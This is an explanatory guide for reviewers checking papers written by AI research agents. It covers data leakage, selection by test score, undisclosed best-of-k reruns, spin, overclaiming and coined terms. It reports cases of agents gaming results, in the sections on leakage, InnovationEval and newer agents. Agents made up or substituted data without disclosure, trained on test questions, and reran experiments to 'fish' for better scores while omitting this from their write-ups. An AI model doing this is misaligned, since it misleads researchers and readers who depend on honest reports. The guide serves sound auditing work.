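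To test benchmark choice, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to pick four. The systems were given only the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory didn't choose by difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it picked any, and did much the same without the scores. The AI Scientist v2 chose more easy datasets when it had the scores. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47.1% of its choices with them and 18.0% without. It chose before running any experiments, so it can't have picked datasets on which its own method had done well, but high accuracy on easy datasets still makes a method look better than it is.

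To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A classifier can't predict which labels were flipped, so without leakage it should score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system had looked at the test data, but some scores exceeded the limit because a system had used a subset of the data or made up its own. The AI Scientist v2 did this in 5 of 20 runs, four of which scored between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did it in 2 of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. A referee can also ask what the highest possible score is. For example, if people disagree about 10% of a benchmark's labels, a score of 97% needs an explanation.

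The test for metric misuse used two equally good metrics that could disagree. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers could make results look worse on either metric by flipping labels on one kind of row. A system that cherry-picks would then report the more flattering metric, but Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the prompt. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when the colour metric would have made the results look better. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, usually because it had substituted a metric of its own. These choices look arbitrary rather than self-serving, but an arbitrarily chosen metric can still mislead readers.

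The last test gave the most worrying result. Both systems run several candidate experiments and use a scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test result. A sound selection step would make the same choices after the change.

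| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore choose partly by test score. The reversal was an extreme case, so it is unknown how much this inflates their published results. Validation and test scores usually agree, and when they do, a selection step that uses the test score will often pick the same candidate as one that doesn't.

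Shah presented the results at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026. According to Library Learning Space (2026), he said that both systems had made up data and p-hacked, and that finding this had taken a lot of sleuthing. The talk drew on the same experiments, so it is not separate evidence. The paper describes the made-up data less harshly, saying that the systems created synthetic datasets, sometimes to save time, and did not always disclose them.

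### What auditors can see in the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults as an auditor. For each fault, they collected 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare, so they planted examples by hand. The model judged the projects either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

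| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. With the files, the auditor caught 78.3% of the faults but also flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, 1,000 projects would produce 78 correct flags and 270 false ones, so 22% of the flags would be right. A referee can use such a flag only to decide where to look.

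A newer auditor, from *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), seems to do better. It checks each relevant action in an agent's record against the rules of the task. It must quote the record for everything it extracts, and a program confirms that the quotation is there. On a benchmark where agents train small language models, it flagged 23 of the 91 runs, including 10 of the 11 that the benchmark's own auditors had caught cheating. The other 13 are not necessarily false alarms, because it also looks for faults that the benchmark's auditors did not check, such as choosing a seed by its score.

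### What newer agents do

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

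The faults in Shi and colleagues' records differ by model. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke the rules most often, and in 22 of 24 instances they had written training data from test questions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules. In three of their four instances, they had rerun the same recipe with other seeds and kept the best score, but four instances are too few to establish a pattern.

### How much identical runs differ

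How much an agent can gain by rerunning depends on how much the scores vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings on a benchmark of 500 software problems. Most papers report a single run, but they ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. One model's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% with identical settings.

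Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, so every run should be the same. But small rounding differences on the servers can change a word, often within the first few percent of a run, and the agent then goes on to a different solution. Standard deviations at temperature zero were as high as 1.8 points, so setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeated runs.

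Newer models have overtaken these open-weight ones. For any model, though, the standard deviation between runs on N tasks is at most 50/√N percentage points if the outcomes on different tasks are independent. This limit is 2.2 points for 500 tasks and 5 points for 100. A 3-point gain from one run on a 100-task benchmark is therefore very weak evidence, unless the agents solve nearly the same tasks every time.

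### The best of ten runs

Suppose a new method and the baseline both average 60%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Researchers run the new method ten times and compare its best run with one run of the baseline. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points. On average, the paper would report 62.3% against 60%, even though the new method is no better.

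| Runs of the new method | Average gain from picking the best | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.3 points | 75% |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 83% |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 91% |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 95% |

The last column is k/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 runs is equally likely to be the highest.

A related mistake is to compare scores based on different numbers of attempts. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' data solved 34.4% of the problems on the first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. Comparing the 52.9% with another agent's first-attempt score would give the first agent an unearned advantage of 18.5 points.

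Picking the best run is reasonable when the goal is a good program. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The resulting programs truly differed in quality, and keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts reliably gave a better one. But when the researchers compared two combinations by the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. So even if a selected run produced a good program, it doesn't show that the method behind it is better than another.

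The highest scores also deserve the most suspicion. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, mostly by training on the labelled evaluation file or by computing features from the batch they were scoring. These ten runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. A referee who has time to check the code of only one run should choose the winning run.

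### Building on false improvements

Agents also misjudge their own results. Shi and colleagues compared agents' conclusions about their experiments with the logged results on two tasks, chip design and a speedrun in which the agent tries to train a small language model to a target error as fast as possible. Of the results that agents called improvements, only 29% on the chip task and 16% on the speedrun beat the run's best result so far. The true share on the speedrun may be even lower, because rerunning the same configuration changed the error by more than most of the agents' changes did.

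The agents then built on these results. On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) started from an improvement that was not real. If a paper describes a method as six improvements found one after another, and 16% of such improvements are real, only about one of the six helps. The referee should ask for an ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures the score again. Each version needs several seeds, because an ablation from single runs has the same problem as the original search.

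### InnovationEval

The best-documented case of undisclosed selection comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026; summarised in Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The technique had to beat a strong baseline, and Epoch AI compared the gain with that of a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen.

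When Fable 5 and Sol stopped making progress, both agents reran nearly identical training runs and let chance raise the score. They knew that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Fable 5's technique had improved nothing. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. At equal training time, the part of Sol's technique that followed the rules achieved only 15% of that gain.

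*Beyond fabrication* also reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates the average more than submitting the single run with the best average. Suppose there are ten equivalent runs on four datasets, and scores vary independently across datasets with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on each. The best run's average would be about 1.2 points too high. Choosing the best run for each dataset would make the average about 2.3 points too high, and no single model would achieve it.

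This was one task with two agents, and Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused. A referee doesn't need to know, because anyone with the transcripts could have counted the reruns that the write-ups left out.

### What to ask the authors

A reviewer first asks how many times each method in the main table was run, including runs that crashed or were stopped early. The logs should confirm the answer. Prime Intellect, which runs the speedrun as a test for agents, found that models exploited the number of samples to pass its statistical test and stopped runs too soon. It now fixes the rule in advance and requires the average error of eight runs to be below 3.27859. The target is 3.28, and the margin leaves roughly a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck. Runs sometimes take little enough compute to be repeated many more times. *fable is sota at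 cifar speedrun and specification gaming* scored every solution over 200 runs.

Reporting the best of k runs is acceptable if the paper says so and treats the baseline in the same way. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for agents, openly reports the best of three runs, excluding invalid submissions. Selection can make a large difference. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues, 2026), an error fell 325-fold in the selected run and more than 100-fold on average over repeated starts. The abstract gives both figures, but the list of highlights gives only the figures from the selected run. If a paper reports only a best run, the referee should ask for the average.

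The baseline needs the same amount of tuning as the new method. If an agent tried 40 settings for its own method and took the baseline's settings from an old paper, the difference in results may only reflect the tuning. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives a good example of a fair comparison. Its method splits an agent's work into parallel branches and continues from the best one. The method beat a single run by 66.0%, but a single run has no alternatives to select from. The better measure is its 44.4% gain over a best-of-N baseline with the same computing budget. A gain can also disappear under a fair comparison. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a case in which advice from a language model added nothing measurable once ordinary automated tuning had the same budget and starting point.

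The paper should also give a confidence interval for the difference between the methods, since separate error bars leave the reader to work it out. Suppose five runs of each method average 61.5% and 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/5) = 0.95 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 3.7, so the data are compatible with no gain at all. The number of runs needed for each method is roughly

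16 × (standard deviation / difference)²,

for 80% power at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs of each method to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Authors who can't afford 36 runs can still publish the result, but they should not call a 1-point difference an improvement. These intervals cover only the luck of the run. A claim about tasks outside the benchmark must also allow for the choice of test questions, preferably by comparing the methods question by question.

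The last request is for a fresh test that runs the chosen method, unchanged, with new seeds on data that played no part in the search. In the example with ten equivalent runs, the 62.3% score would fall back to about 60%. New seeds remove the luck of the selected run, but they can't show whether the agent fitted its method to the test questions. A public test set that the agent has scored itself on many times is therefore not enough.

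Data from a later period make the test harder. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the agents' programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code when tested on flights from the following year. Selection can't explain that drop, because no program had been chosen by its score on the hidden test set. The agents had tuned their programs to one year's flights, so a paper that claims to predict flight delays in general would need to report the later figure in its abstract.

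## Comparing each claim with its evidence

A paper about the flight-delay programs would overclaim if its abstract said they predict delays in general. A referee can catch this without new analysis by listing each of the paper's claims with the result behind it.

### Listing the claims

The referee starts with the title, abstract and conclusion, because many readers see little else. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that clinicians read abstracts 2.4 times as often as whole papers. The referee copies out each sentence that states a finding or a contribution, splitting any that make two claims. The list is usually short. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,641 such sentences from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, or about 12 per paper.

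The referee writes the supporting table entry, figure or test beside each claim. The results section is the best place to look for this, since the discussion often repeats the abstract's wording. If no result supports a claim, the referee asks the authors for one. The referee then compares each remaining claim with its evidence on five points: cause or association, population, size, certainty and novelty.

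Suppose a research agent writes in an abstract, "We show for the first time that working from home dramatically reduces burnout among employees." The agent analysed a single survey of 840 software developers in Germany. The 420 who worked mostly from home scored 3.1 points lower on a burnout scale from 0 to 100 than the 420 who worked mostly in an office. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.4 to 5.8 points, p is 0.025, and the standard deviation of the scores is 20 points.

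| Point | Words in the claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or association | "reduces" | An association. Nobody assigned the developers to home or office, and those with easier jobs may be freer to stay at home. |
| Population | "employees" | Software developers in Germany |
| Size | "dramatically" | 3.1 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. A random home worker would score lower than a random office worker about 54% of the time. |
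| Certainty | "We show" | A marginal p-value, which favours an association by at most 4 to 1 |
| Novelty | "for the first time" | Nothing, because a quick search finds three earlier surveys on the same question |

Rewritten to claim only what the evidence supports, the sentence reads: "In a survey of 840 German software developers, those who worked mostly from home scored 3.1 points lower on a 100-point burnout scale than those who worked mostly in an office (95% interval 0.4 to 5.8). The survey cannot show whether working from home caused the difference." This version is longer, but it lets readers judge whether the result matters.

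Novelty is the only one of the five points that can't be checked against the paper's own data, because it depends on what other people have published. Agents can be careless about claiming it. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research in which drafts contained claims such as "first ever comprehensive assessment" even when the results were statistically invalid. Only one attempt produced a published paper, and people had to tone down its claims.

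### Spin in clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied this kind of overclaiming for years and call it spin. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviews 35 reports on spin and defines it as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and makes them look more favourable. Clinical trials are good for studying spin because they normally name a primary outcome in advance, which anyone can compare with the conclusion.

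In 2010 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues looked at trials whose primary outcome was not significant and found spin in about 60% of the abstracts. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* later found it in 57% of the abstracts of 93 such heart trials. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 25 of 71 trials on myeloma, a blood cancer. In 20 of the 25, the authors used optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

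*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* sets out Boutron's classification of spin, which includes less obvious methods. Authors may lead with a secondary outcome or a subgroup that happened to reach significance. They may compare patients' results with their own results before treatment instead of with the control group's, or treat a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well.

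It is hard to word a conclusion so that it matches the evidence. In a breast cancer trial with 400 patients, which Yun and colleagues reprint, the hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The published abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one, but the interval includes a hazard 14% higher. Boutron's team rewrote the abstract to remove the spin, concluding that the treatment "was not more effective". That is also too strong, because the interval includes a hazard 26% lower. The trial did not establish which treatment was better.

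In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin affects readers by randomly giving 300 clinicians either an abstract with spin or a version rewritten without it. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a 0–10 scale, though the p-value was marginal (p = 0.030). The evidence for lay readers is stronger. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”* (2019), patients and carers who read news stories with spin rated the benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher, with p below 0.001 in all three trials.

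A paper by an agent rarely has a registered primary outcome, so the referee has to compare the abstract with the user's prompt or the agent's saved plan.

### Causal claims without causal verbs

Causal verbs like "reduces" are easy to spot and common in observational research. *Watch your language* compiles earlier counts, including one that found causal wording in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) examined 60 papers that *The BMJ* published in 2018. Of these, 48% used causal language throughout and 20% mixed causal and non-causal language.

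The mixed papers are the clearest cases for a referee, since the authors can't have meant both. A paper that uses causal language throughout is sometimes right to do so. For example, economists who study a policy that reached some regions before others may have good grounds for a causal conclusion. The paper should then state and defend the assumptions that conclusion depends on.

Replacing a causal verb with an associational one doesn't always remove the causal claim. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber et al., 2022) screened 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals. The most common linking word in the abstracts was "associate", and over half of the study's reviewers thought that "association" implied at least some causation. The term "risk factor" can also imply causation. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* found it in 59 of 66 articles,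 and some of those articles discussed risk factors as targets for intervention.

A paper's recommendations are therefore worth checking against the verbs it uses to describe its findings. If the burnout paper reports only an association but advises employers to let staff work from home, it has made a causal claim, because the advice makes sense only if working from home lowers burnout.

### How language models broaden a conclusion

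A model can broaden a claim when summarising it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models for this, using 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether a summary applied a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice.

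In one case, the original abstract said that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained far more:

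| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple prompt | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Three of the four models did worse when told to be accurate. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*.

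These percentages are not error rates, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted "is associated" in place of "was associated" as a broader claim without judging whether the evidence justified it. They also recommend Claude, partly because its summaries "did not significantly differ" from the originals. Claude models had the lowest rates, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that their summaries are faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40 of 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts did, and the difference only just missed significance (p = 0.064).

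All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current agents may behave differently. The three changes are still worth looking for when a referee compares an agent's results section with its abstract.

Spin can also sway models. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from Boutron's trial, with spin in one abstract of each pair. Spin had raised clinicians' ratings of the treatment by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's rating by more. This was true even of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could tell which abstracts had spin 97% of the time when asked.

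Part of that difference may be reasonable, because some rewritten abstracts include unfavourable results that the originals left out. For instance, the breast cancer abstract rewritten without spin adds the number of deaths. But a referee who has a model summarise a paper should give it the results tables as well as the abstract, and ask it directly about spin.

### The shadow evaluations

Some newer agents instead write papers full of caveats and negative findings. The best evidence comes from the two six-day experiments mentioned earlier, which Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

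Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to raise an alarm when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had GPU time, full web access and $3,000 of model use for each question.

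The reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature search and the engineering, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own. But the agents quickly abandoned those hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, often synthetic or chosen by hand.

The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than four days left, it settled on a negative result and argued that no detector of the kind requested could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

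The agent also proposed a simpler test that did not use the model's internals, and reported that this test beat two established methods. That comparison used only synthetic changes to the data. On real changes, the test's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper did not compare it with the established methods there.

The agents knew about many of these problems. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the TabPFN paper's negative claim. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, though they also ran some further experiments. Neither rethought its approach, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

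A referee can check a negative claim by asking how small a difference the experiment could have detected. Suppose a paper compares two detectors on 50 separate cases each, finds that both are right about 70% of the time, and concludes that the new one has no advantage. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 18 percentage points in each direction, so the new detector could be much better. Narrowing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 cases per detector.

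Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure. The researchers disclosed that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did find a real dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way.

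They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a finding look better. The main fault was a conclusion much broader than the experiments, so tracing the numbers would not have revealed it.

### When caveats hide the result

A paper can contain many caveats and still overclaim. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations, and said it sometimes overstated them, but he gave it the lowest possible score because its central claim didn't follow from the evidence. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its prose "dense and heavily hedged" and had trouble working out what the agent had done.

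Cautious wording can also understate a result. Suppose the agent had written: "Our findings may suggest that remote work could potentially be linked to burnout in some settings." No survey result could contradict this sentence, and it leaves out whether home workers were better or worse off. The 3.1-point difference between the two groups in the sample is a fact, so the agent can state it without "may". Its cause is uncertain, and so is whether it holds for other developers.

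In a useful caveat, the authors name a specific doubt and explain how it would change the conclusion. For example, they might write, "Developers with easier jobs may be more likely to work from home, which could produce the same difference." The referee can test an abstract by trying to write its main finding in one sentence, with a number. If the referee can't, the authors should rewrite the abstract before anyone discusses its tone. The abstract should also include any caveat that could overturn the main finding.

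### Scoring overstatement automatically

James and colleagues built RIGOURATE, a system that automates part of this comparison. It scores each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated) and gives a short explanation. A claim counts as overstated if its wording goes beyond what the paper's own methods and results support, even if the claim is true.

The researchers had eight models pick out the claims in each paper's abstract and introduction, then find the sentences, tables and figures in the rest of the paper that supported them. A majority vote settled disagreements. The models then scored each claim, first using the paper alone and then using the paper and its peer reviews. The researchers used the results to train one model to find evidence and another to score claims.

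The evidence finder is the weaker part. On average, its top 20 passages included 48% of the passages the eight models had marked as relevant, so a claim may look unsupported only because the program missed its evidence. The scoring model's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the eight models' average scores and differed from them by 0.15 on average. It used evidence that the eight models had selected, so these figures don't include the evidence finder's mistakes.

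They also measure agreement with other models, which could all be wrong in the same way. As a check, two people with PhD-level training rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. That is encouraging, but 30 claims are too few to show which kinds of overclaim the system misses.

The researchers also wrote several versions of one claim about how a model represents sentences. A version with the words "formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper had experiments but no proof. A plainer version beginning "We find" scored 0.2. The lowest score, 0.1, went to a vague version that described the effect as "one of several dynamics". An agent could therefore lower its score by making its claims vaguer, so a low score doesn't mean that a claim is clear or useful. James and colleagues recommend that a person look more closely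 at claims with high scores.

### Where lists of patterns fail

A simpler approach is to search for typical overclaims. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a system that uses Claude to produce systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. Near the end, it scans the draft for 12 patterns:

| Pattern | Example | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Causal verb for observational data | "Smoking caused increased mortality" | The study design |
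| Population too broad | "All patients with cancer should", from a study of one type of breast cancer | Who took part |
| Recommendation without the quality of the evidence | "Clinicians should prescribe" | How good the evidence is |
| Unsupported superlative | "The most effective treatment" | What other studies found |
| Certainty about an uncertain result | "This clearly demonstrates" | The confidence interval |
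| Conclusion about an outcome nobody measured | A safety claim from data on benefits | Which outcomes the studies measured |
| Ignoring disagreement between studies | "Treatment consistently improves" | How much the results vary |
| Treating significance as importance | "Highly significant (p<0.001)" | The size of the effect |
| Treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect | "No difference in mortality was found", from two small trials | The power |
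| Playing down harms | Long discussion of benefits, one sentence on safety | All the results |
| Long-term claim from a short study | "Long-term survival benefit", from 12 months of data | The length of follow-up |
| Superiority over an untested treatment | "Superior to standard chemotherapy" | What the studies compared |

The list is a good reminder for a referee, and most of it applies outside medicine. But Lin and Yeh have not measured how many overclaims the scan finds or how many of its flags are correct. The last column shows why searching for suspicious words can't be enough, since the fact that determines whether the wording overclaims is nearly always elsewhere in the paper.

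A word search based on these patterns can flag harmless sentences and miss overclaims. In the imaginary burnout paper, it would correctly flag "This clearly proves that working from home reduces burnout". It would also flag "Only 12 of the 840 developers skipped a question", because "only" can be an unsupported superlative, though here it is harmless. It would miss "Our results suggest that working from home is associated with slightly lower burnout among office staff", which is cautious about cause, size and certainty but too broad, because the survey covered only software developers.

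The pattern for overly broad populations covers this mistake in principle, but to find it, the checker has to compare "office staff" with the description of the sample, as a referee would. A word search would also miss the problem in LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide, which omits the length of the trial.

An agent can also check its own draft against such a list before submitting it. If it replaces "proves" with "suggests" but keeps "office staff", the paper will pass the scan and still be wrong about whom the result describes.

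## Testing coined terms and reading past polished prose

A coined term is a new name that a paper introduces, whether or not the thing it names is new. The name can imply a claim, which is harder to spot than one stated in a sentence. A referee can check "working from home reduces burnout" word by word, but if an agent calls a small difference on a survey scale "proximity fatigue", readers may picture a medical condition before they have seen any evidence of one.

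### How a new name misleads

A new name can make an old idea look new. Psychologists call treating one thing as two because it has two names the jangle fallacy. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Güss and Powell, 2026) examines the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Researchers have called the pair automatic and controlled processing, heuristic and analytic processing, Type 1 and Type 2, and System 1 and System 2. Güss and Powell compared the definitions, partly with a language model, and concluded that they describe much the same thing. A reader who doesn't know this may count studies of the same idea as separate discoveries.

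A name can also make one measurement look like a general ability. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call such names suggestive definitions, because their everyday meaning implies more than the research has shown. In machine learning, "reading comprehension" has come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. In one of those datasets, a single sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several.

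Sometimes a coined term takes the place of an argument. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks, credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of values inside the network during training. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the paper never specified how to measure those changes. A later paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train, and other work suggests that the original explanation may be wrong.

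People who read a lot of AI-written text report the same habit in it. tropes.fyi's *Invented Concept Labels*, an entry in an online directory of AI writing habits, describes how models attach words such as "paradox", "trap" or "creep" to a subject, then use the result, such as "supervision paradox" or "workload creep", as if it were an established term. The entry is a practitioner's observation and gives no counts. Direct measurements of coined terms in AI-written papers are scarce, and there seem to be none from 2026, so nobody knows whether agents coin more terms than people do. The examples from psychology and machine learning all came from human authors, so a coined term is not evidence that an agent wrote the paper.

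### Four tests on an invented term

Suppose the agent that surveyed 840 German software developers had written, "We identify proximity fatigue, a hidden cost of office work that explains why employees resign." The paper's methods section defines the term as the difference in average burnout score between developers who work mostly in an office and those who work mostly at home. The difference was 3.1 points on a 100-point scale.

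The referee first replaces the term with its definition, so the sentence becomes "We identify a 3.1-point difference in average burnout scores between office and home workers, a hidden cost of office work that explains why employees resign." The survey supports only the 3.1-point difference. "Cost" implies that office work causes the difference, which the survey can't show, and nobody asked the developers about resigning. If the paper doesn't define the term, the referee should ask for a definition before going further.

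The referee should next look for earlier names for the same idea by searching for the words in its definition. A search for "proximity fatigue" will find nothing, because the agent has just invented the term, but "burnout" and "remote work" would bring up the three earlier surveys on the same question. Language models can help because they can match ideas that share no words, and *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes using them, together with experts, to map overlapping concepts in psychology. Asking a model for earlier studies that measured the same thing is better than asking whether the idea is new, because the referee can open the studies and check.

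A model's opinion of the term itself is less useful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes 13 cases in which a model accepted a criticism of a paper that both human experts had rejected. The criticisms all used precise technical wording, and the model had not checked them properly against the paper. These cases came from reviews, but a new term used confidently in a paper might have the same effect.

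If the authors built a scale for their new concept, they can test whether it measures anything new by giving people the old scale too. Say that scores for proximity fatigue and burnout have a correlation of 0.78. Random error in both scales lowers that figure, and the usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If both reliabilities are 0.85, the corrected correlation is 0.78/0.85, or 0.92. The agent would then have renamed burnout.

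The referee should also ask what measurement would show that what the term describes is absent. By the agent's definition, proximity fatigue is absent if the two groups have the same average score, so the term passes. But if the discussion adds that home workers with high burnout have "residual proximity fatigue" from earlier office jobs, high scores in either group would support the idea, and no result from this survey could count against it.

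Finally, the term must keep one meaning throughout, which the referee can check by searching for each use. In the methods section, proximity fatigue is a gap between the averages of two groups, so a single developer can't have it. Yet in the discussion, the agent recommends home working for "developers with high proximity fatigue".

Established terms can also fail this last test. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of "generalisation", which can mean that a model works on new data from the same source or that it works on a different population. A paper may demonstrate the first and use the same word to claim the second.

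The agent's paper could drop "proximity fatigue" and report the difference without losing anything. A new term is justified if no existing name fits, the authors can define it exactly, and they use it often enough to save the reader trouble. The selection multiplier is a good example, because it has an exact formula and every sentence about it would be a line longer without the name. Authors can even use a colourful comparison if they keep it apart from the evidence. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper on dropout, a training method, for confining its speculation about sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation".

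### Terms that nobody meant to coin

Some strange terms are mistakes made by paraphrasing software, which paper mills (companies that sell fake papers) use to get copied text past plagiarism checks. The software also rewrites stock phrases, so "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness" and "random forest", a standard prediction method, becomes "arbitrary timberland". A program called the Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for these tortured phrases, and a person then checks each hit. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that researchers writing in a second language may produce awkward sentences but usually know the standard terms of their field. A tortured phrase is therefore a reason to look for copied text.

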